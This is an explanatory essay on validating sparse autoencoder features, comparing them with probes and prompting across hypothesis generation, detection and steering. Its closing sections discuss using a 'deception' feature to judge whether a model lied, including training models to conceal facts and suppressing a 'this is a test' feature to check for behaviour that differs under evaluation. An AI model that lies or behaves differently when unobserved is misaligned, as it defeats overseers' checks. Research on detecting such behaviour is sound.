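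Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory* describes a proper multitrait-multimethod matrix for circuits, which are groups of model components that together perform a task. The traits are circuits for different tasks, and the methods are different ways of finding them. The paper requires correlations between different methods' results for the same circuit to be highest, followed by correlations between different circuits found by the same method, and then by correlations between different circuits found by different methods. It is a mistake to require the last two to differ, because they would be equal in the best possible case, where the method has no effect on the results.

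*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) comes closer to a multitrait study of SAEs. It scores SAE features and probes on several known concepts at once, and one of its measures is near 1 only if a feature predicts a single concept. That measure would detect a deception feature that also predicts fiction. The measures can show that a feature isn't selective, but because they compare each feature with only one set of known concept values, they can't separate the effect of the concept from the effect of how it was measured.

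*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration of method variance inside language models. It studies function vectors, which can make a model perform a task such as giving a word's opposite. Researchers build these vectors from the outputs of a few attention heads, components that move information between tokens. The experiment crossed seven relations, such as opposites and synonyms, with three prompt formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

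The function vectors grouped by format. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, although most pairs represented different relations. By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, this is a severe failure to discriminate between relations within a method. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice.

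The format also affected the model's output. In one test, the model was given "salty" in a prompt that mixed opposites with translation into French. The opposites vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the one from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. Opiełka and colleagues then built vectors from heads whose outputs stayed similar for the same relation across formats. The multiple-choice version of the new opposites vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points.

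The study shows why the texts in a feature matrix should come in several formats, even though function vectors are not SAE features and cosine similarities between vectors are not correlations across texts. A researcher who tested the function vectors only on English open questions would have seen them work well and had no reason to suspect a problem.

Outside interpretability, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the same reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. Existing benchmarks didn't measure each concept by the same set of methods, so the researchers couldn't build a complete matrix. They instead grouped the benchmarks by concept and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias,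 were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Researchers studying dictionaries should plan to measure each trait by the same methods before they collect data, because existing scores probably won't form a complete matrix.

A proposed matrix for language-model evaluation has a similar gap. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine metrics by the trait they measure and the kind of prompt change they use, but it applies each method to only one trait. Paraphrasing, for instance, appears only under instability, and prompts about contested questions appear only under coverage of viewpoints. The matrix therefore provides no correlations between different traits measured in the same way. The classification is useful, but researchers would need to add more measures to estimate method variance.

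### Objections to the design

The matrix requires a list of concepts, but researchers can still use it with dictionaries trained to discover concepts nobody has listed, because discovery and validation are separate stages. A researcher can find a feature by browsing, guess that it represents deception, and then settle on a list of concepts and collect new texts to test the guess.

The objection is right that the matrix tests only the rivals someone thought to include. Campbell and Fiske accept this and say researchers can never show that a trait differs from all others. They say social poise is probably easy to distinguish from an interest in art, but a good test should also distinguish social poise from leadership. The invented matrix has no measures of secrecy, so the deception feature could be a secrecy feature and still give the same results.

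A second problem, which Enkhbayar addressed with knockoffs, is that features look better than they are when researchers pick them after a search. If 16,384 features were all unrelated to deception, the highest correlation with annotations of 300 texts would still typically be about 0.23 by chance, under a normal approximation. The team should use a simpler remedy here, which is to choose its features on one set of texts and calculate the matrix on another. A correlation that arose by chance in the first set will probably fall toward zero in the second.

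Critics can also object that no two methods are completely independent. The feature and the probe use the same activations, and the probe may have been trained on labels from the same annotators who rate the test texts. Campbell and Fiske agree, and think researchers can usually hope only for evidence of relative validity. If two methods share a bias that raises all their correlations by a similar amount, the validity values will still stand out above the others. In the invented matrix, the deception feature's 0.45 correlation with the deception probe matters mainly because its correlation with the fiction probe is only 0.18.

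This reply doesn't work for a bias about one concept. If the probe and the annotators both classify irony as lying, only some of the correlations will rise, and comparing them won't reveal the error. The team can reduce this risk by having one group label the probe's training texts and another label the test texts, each with its own written instructions, and by including clearly ironic texts whose writers have explained what they meant.

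The criteria are also informal. Campbell and Fiske don't say how large a validity value must be or how many exceptions are acceptable. They deliberately avoided summary statistics because they wanted researchers to improve their tests rather than pass final judgement on them. But some differences in a matrix will be due to chance. For the gap between 0.60 and 0.45 in the invented example, a standard test for two correlations that share a measure gives $t \approx 2.6$ with 300 texts, which is significant at the 5% level. With 100 texts, $t$ would be about 1.5, and the team couldn't rule out chance.

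### What factor models add

Confirmatory factor models offer a more formal approach. The researcher specifies in advance which traits and methods affect each score, and software estimates how strong each effect is. The usual model is a more flexible version of the one for method variance, in which every score has its own strengths:

$$X_{ij} = \lambda_{ij} T_i + \mu_{ij} M_j + E_{ij}$$

This lets the researcher estimate how much the trait and the method each contribute to a score. For the deception feature, the invented correlations fit the model with $\lambda = 0.51$ and $\mu = 0.71$. Squaring these values attributes about 26% of the variation to deception, 50% to whatever the features have in common, and the rest to error and other influences. The four criteria could show that the feature had a problem, but not how much the trait and the method each contributed.

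In practice, attempts to fit these models often fail. The fullest version allows traits to correlate with each other and methods to correlate with each other. Marsh and colleagues report that the software often finds no stable solution for this version, or returns impossible results such as negative variances, even on simulated data designed to fit the model. This is partly because correlated traits and correlated methods can produce the same pattern in the data. If a deception feature correlates with a fiction probe, the two concepts may be related, or the feature and the probe may share a bias.

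Simpler versions are more stable because they restrict the methods, for instance by assuming that the methods are uncorrelated. The invented example makes this assumption, but it would be doubtful in a real study because features and probes use the same activations. If the assumption is wrong, the estimated effect of the concepts may include agreement that comes from the shared activations. Specialists disagree on which version to use. SAE activations add a difficulty because they are zero on most texts, while standard estimation methods work best with roughly normal scores.

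As a compromise, Marsh and colleagues propose measuring each combination of trait and method with several indicators, such as different survey questions, and using a factor model only to remove measurement error from the correlations. They then apply Campbell and Fiske's criteria to the corrected matrix, testing each comparison for significance. Their example uses 18,047 students and five traits, including interest and achievement, in each of five school subjects.

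For dictionary features, paraphrases of each text could serve as the indicators. Scoring the paraphrases with features and probes would take little effort, but annotating them would take a lot. With 300 texts, three versions of each and three concepts, each panel member would have to give 2,700 ratings. A team with a smaller budget could start with Campbell and Fiske's original criteria, held-out texts and confidence intervals, which would have been enough to find the problem in the invented example.

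## How much evidence each use of a feature needs

A researcher who wants ideas about why customers complain doesn't need a multitrait-multimethod study of every feature. If a feature suggests a bad idea, reading more complaints will expose it. A safety team that takes an inactive deception feature as evidence that a model isn't being deceptive could be wrong and never find out. Under Kane's method, each use of a score has its own argument, and these two uses need very different evidence.

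| Use | Most harmful error | Evidence that is usually enough |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses about data | Believing a hypothesis that nobody has checked | A test of the hypothesis on new data, without the feature |
| Detecting a known concept | Misses and false alarms on the texts people care about | Accuracy against trusted labels on such texts, compared with a probe |
| Steering a model | No effect, or unwanted side effects | Ratings of the output on new prompts, compared with prompting and fine-tuning |
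| Supporting a safety claim about a model | False reassurance | Tests on the model's own behaviour, including similar but harmless cases, and interventions |

### Suggesting hypotheses about data

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) automate the search for hypotheses about questions such as what makes people click on a headline. They train a small SAE on text embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text. A regression picks out the features that best predict clicks, and a language model labels them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks.

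They also prove that a predictive feature with an accurate label gives a predictive hypothesis. Let $Z$ be 1 if the feature fires on a text, $\hat{Z}$ be 1 if the text contains the labeled concept, and $Y$ be an outcome between 0 and 1. The separation score measures how much the average outcome differs between texts with and without the feature:

$$S(Z) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\right|$$

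The score for the concept, $S(\hat{Z})$, has the same form. The two can differ only by a limited amount:

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{precision}, \text{recall}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

Precision and recall here describe how well the label predicts the feature. Suppose the feature and the concept each occur in 5% of headlines, and precision and recall are both 0.9. Then $\delta = 0.1/0.95 \approx 0.11$, so if the feature has a separation of 0.30, the theorem guarantees that the hypothesis has a separation of at least 0.19. If precision and recall are only 0.7, $\delta$ is about 0.32, which is larger than the feature's separation, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

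Real effects are often too small for the theorem to guarantee them. The method's significant hypotheses about headlines had separations of 0.09 to 0.26. For a feature in this range that fires on 5% of headlines, the theorem would guarantee an effect only if the label's precision and recall exceeded a threshold between 75% and 91%, depending on the feature's separation. The theorem explains why the method can work, but evidence for a particular hypothesis has to come from testing it.

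Movva and colleagues ran such a test on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches from the US Congress, with 20 hypotheses for each. A language model marked which texts contained each concept, using only texts that the method had not used. The researchers then checked whether these marks predicted the outcome, with a strict significance threshold to account for testing 20 hypotheses. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 passed, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. The lead was larger for headlines (15 against at most 5) than for restaurant reviews (15 against at most 12).

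This test doesn't use the SAE, so a bad feature can't make a false hypothesis pass. Suppose that, in the legal-text example, readers complain about every contract and about nothing else. Dictionary B's law feature never fires on contracts, so the complaint rate is zero when it fires and one in three when it doesn't. A researcher who trusted the label "legal text" would conclude that legal texts attract fewer complaints. A researcher who marked every text as legal or not would find complaints about half of the legal texts and none of the others, and would reject that hypothesis.

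*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks in which the user names a concept from tasks in which the user wants to find one. Someone detecting or amplifying a known concept depends on the feature throughout, whereas someone looking for a concept can drop the activations once the feature has suggested it and annotate the data directly. "Unknown" means only that the user didn't know which concept would answer the question. For example, an editor knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts clicks.

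Peng and colleagues use this distinction to explain why SAEs have done badly in some studies and well in others. It fits the main examples, but they don't treat it as a strict rule, and they acknowledge promising results with known concepts. A critic could accept the distinction and still think that the most important problems, such as controlling a model, involve known concepts. Peng and colleagues reply that many fields have important questions about unknown concepts, such as which symptoms in medical records predict a patient's outcome.

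Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the same approach to the behaviour of language models. They run the models' answers through a separate "reader" model with an SAE and look for features that fire more often on one model's answers. A language model then checks every answer for the property that a feature suggests. In one comparison, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. Finding differences this way used roughly two to eight times fewer tokens than asking a language model to find them directly.

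An independent test can identify false hypotheses, but it can't find hypotheses that were missed. A hypothesis is likely to be missed if no feature fires on the relevant concept, or if the feature's label is too vague to notice. The dictionary that Jiang and colleagues used had 65,536 features but only 61,521 descriptions, possibly because its developer had removed many harmful features. Searching those descriptions could reveal real differences between models, but finding no harmful differences would be very weak evidence that none exist.

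The language model that marks the texts can misunderstand a concept, so people should check a sample of its marks. Passing the test establishes only a correlation. Headlines that mention shock may differ from others in several ways, so an editor would have to vary the shock alone to find out whether it causes the clicks. Researchers who test hundreds of concepts at once also need to control false discoveries, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends pairing large-scale hypothesis generation with formal statistical testing for this purpose.

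### Detecting a known concept

Someone who wants to find every harmful request in a chat log already knows the concept, and needs a detector that agrees with a trusted judgement of which requests are harmful. Psychologists call this kind of agreement criterion validity, which is how well a score agrees with an accepted standard. The standard can be available at the same time as the score, like a doctor's diagnosis for a depression questionnaire, or come later, like university grades for an admissions test.

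Criterion validity is easier to establish than construct validity because it requires no theory of what the score measures. But the score has to agree with the criterion on the texts where people will use the feature as a detector, and at the threshold they will use. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a feature flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 requests, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the requests it flagged would be harmful.

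Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of SAEs with ordinary classifiers in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they trained five kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to small neural networks, on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They also trained logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

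Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAEs to the available methods improved results on new data. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data, because choosing the best of many SAEs by their test scores would favour SAEs unfairly. With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure selected an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAEs slightly lowered average accuracy.

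They expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where knowing the right concepts in advance should make up for poor data:

| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
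| Changed texts | Eight tasks with new languages, altered names or harder examples | SAEs often did worse than logistic regression |

Earlier work had reported a small advantage for SAEs on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by letting the SAE classifier use every token of a text while the ordinary classifier used only the last. The SAE classifier then outperformed the ordinary one on 19.6% of 60 tasks. When the ordinary classifier could also combine tokens, that share fell to 8.7%.

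Other evaluations had similar results. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested how well methods detect 500 concepts in synthetic texts. According to Peng and colleagues, four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, beat the SAE. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could detect harmful intent in kinds of user prompts that differed from the training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also need little compute. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of basic SAE research for the time being.

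Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, when designers were mostly trying to improve reconstruction. Newer designs were slightly better for classification, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an online summary of the study, argues that without measurable improvement on a useful task, it isn't clear whether researchers are getting better at understanding models.

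### Why a feature can lose to a probe and still be valid

If a probe outperforms a feature, that is a good reason not to use the feature as a detector when labeled examples are available. It is much weaker evidence that the feature fails to measure its concept, because a probe has advantages unrelated to validity.

An SAE computes its features from the activation vector, so the features can't contain any information about a concept that the vector lacks, and they usually lose some. With enough training data, the best classifier on the full vector must therefore do at least as well as the best classifier on the features. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give only a mild advantage when data are scarce.

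A probe also learns to predict the labels from any available clues, including ones unrelated to the concept. One of the 113 tasks was to distinguish ChatGPT's text from people's. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature with an AUROC of 0.82 on this task fired mainly on punctuation. In this dataset, ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and human texts were more likely to end in a space. The ordinary probe had also learned to respond to punctuation. The feature and the probe both had some criterion validity on this dataset, but neither measured authorship, and a person could evade such a detector by deleting the last character.

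The labels used to evaluate a feature can also be wrong. In a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, at least two of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the marks. On sentences where the original marks appeared to be wrong, a single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But the two had about the same accuracy across all the sentences when scored against the corrected marks, so the feature must have done worse on the rest. The result shows that faulty labels can hide what a feature gets right, but not that the feature is better at classifying grammaticality overall.

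A feature and its label can also fail separately. The best feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label described names of researchers and scientific authors, so it needed a new label. The best feature for headlines from the Obama years had an AUROC of 0.782, but it responded to strings of numbers. Relabeling it "Obama administration" would have been a mistake, because it only happened to predict the period in this collection.

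Some failures do count against a feature. One that seemed to represent mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. It never fired on the French phrase for "living room", and it responded less to every other language tested than to English. The feature is a valid detector of the English phrase but not of the concept.

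Kantamneni and colleagues' results also weaken the general case for SAEs. If dictionaries contained the concepts a model uses, one would expect a few features to work especially well with only a handful of training examples, and they didn't. But a team with a particular feature still has to test that feature.

### Steering a model

A feature used for steering should be judged by the model's output. A user who wants a chatbot to talk about baseball needs answers that mention baseball, follow the instruction and read well. The feature doesn't have to fire reliably on texts about baseball, because the user sets its activation directly.

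AxBench compared methods on these three qualities. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs did worse than both. Peng and colleagues point out that developers train language models to follow instructions, so prompting should excel at getting a model to mention baseball. The comparison is therefore a poor test of whether a baseball feature is valid, but it is fair for a user who only wants the result, because prompting is also easier.

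More recent work suggests that the choice of features was a large part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They matched each tag to features that fired often on posts with that tag and rarely on others. They then used the output score from Arad and colleagues to discard features with little direct effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. With these features, SAE steering still did worse than prompting, but it came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights.

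The improvement is real but easy to overstate. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts for which the dictionary had a good feature, whereas AxBench specified its concepts beforehand. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, while AxBench used one strength for all. They took their LoRA score from the original benchmark, so the two methods were not steering toward the same concepts. The study shows that some features steer well once someone has found and tuned them, but not that a person who starts with a concept will usually find such a feature.

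Before relying on a steering feature, a team should test it on new prompts, compare its effect with that of a simple instruction, and check behaviour that the feature isn't meant to affect. A feature that makes a chatbot more polite may also make it agree with users' mistakes, and ratings for politeness and fluency wouldn't reveal this.

### Claims about what a model represents

A laboratory that assesses a new model may want to report what the model represents as well as what it does. Peng and colleagues class this as discovery and think such hypotheses are also easy to check. That is right for hypotheses about headlines, which researchers can test by annotating the texts instead of using the activations. But annotating texts can't settle a claim about a model's internal processing, because the claim is about the activations themselves.

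Their own example shows how much more evidence such a claim needs. Lindsey and colleagues investigated whether a model had planned a rhyme or improvised it. The model wrote the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and then a second line ending in "rabbit". They found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and confirmed its role with interventions. The feature also had to be specific because, as Peng and colleagues note, a feature for animals in general wouldn't have distinguished planning from improvisation. These findings support the claim that the model planned this rhyme, though not that it plans everything it writes.

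The wording of a safety report should match the checks behind it in the same way. These are some statements a laboratory might make about a deception feature, with the evidence each would need:

| Statement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "A feature labeled 'deception' fired during the test." | The recorded activations |
| "The feature fires when this model lies." | Cases where investigators know from other evidence that the model lied, and similar cases where it was honest |
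| "The model represented its answer as a lie." | Also, interventions showing that later layers treat the activation as information about lying |
| "The model was probably honest, because the feature was silent." | A low miss rate on lies like those the test might have produced |

The first statement is accurate, but it can lead readers to believe the second or third. A laboratory that has checked only the label's autointerpretation score should say so next to the statement.

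The last statement is the hardest to support. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that an answer is a lie, and the feature misses 40% of this model's lies and fires on 5% of its honest answers. If the feature stays silent, the chance of a lie falls only to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 4.5\%$$

With a miss rate of 10%, it would fall to about 1.2%. The investigators therefore need to know the miss rate, and a small test can't show that it is low. Even if the feature fired on all 30 known lies in a test, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 known lies with no misses.

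Those lies also have to resemble the ones that worry the laboratory. Instructing a model to lie is the easiest way to collect examples, but the model may process that task differently from hiding something without being told to. Training a model to conceal a known fact gives a better criterion, because investigators know the truth and the prompt doesn't call for a lie. Lies that researchers trained into a model still differ from lies that arose without their knowledge, though, and the living-room feature failed across a much smaller difference, between English and French.

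Investigators should also check which model's activations the features describe. Jiang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash in some prompts that it was being evaluated, and the suggested differences in its answers included more structured thinking and more formal definitions. Their SAE features described activations in the reader model, Llama 3.3 70B. The result is therefore evidence that telling Gemini about the evaluation changed what it wrote, which is useful for designing tests, but not that Gemini internally represents being evaluated.

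Interventions during a safety test need their own controls. A laboratory might turn down a feature for "this is a test" to see how a model behaves when it no longer represents its situation as a possible test. If the model then misbehaves more, the laboratory has to rule out general disruption by turning down unrelated features too, as in any steering experiment. If the model behaves just as well as before, the laboratory also has to show that the intervention removed that representation, for example by asking the model whether it is being tested and checking for signs of it that don't depend on the model's answer.
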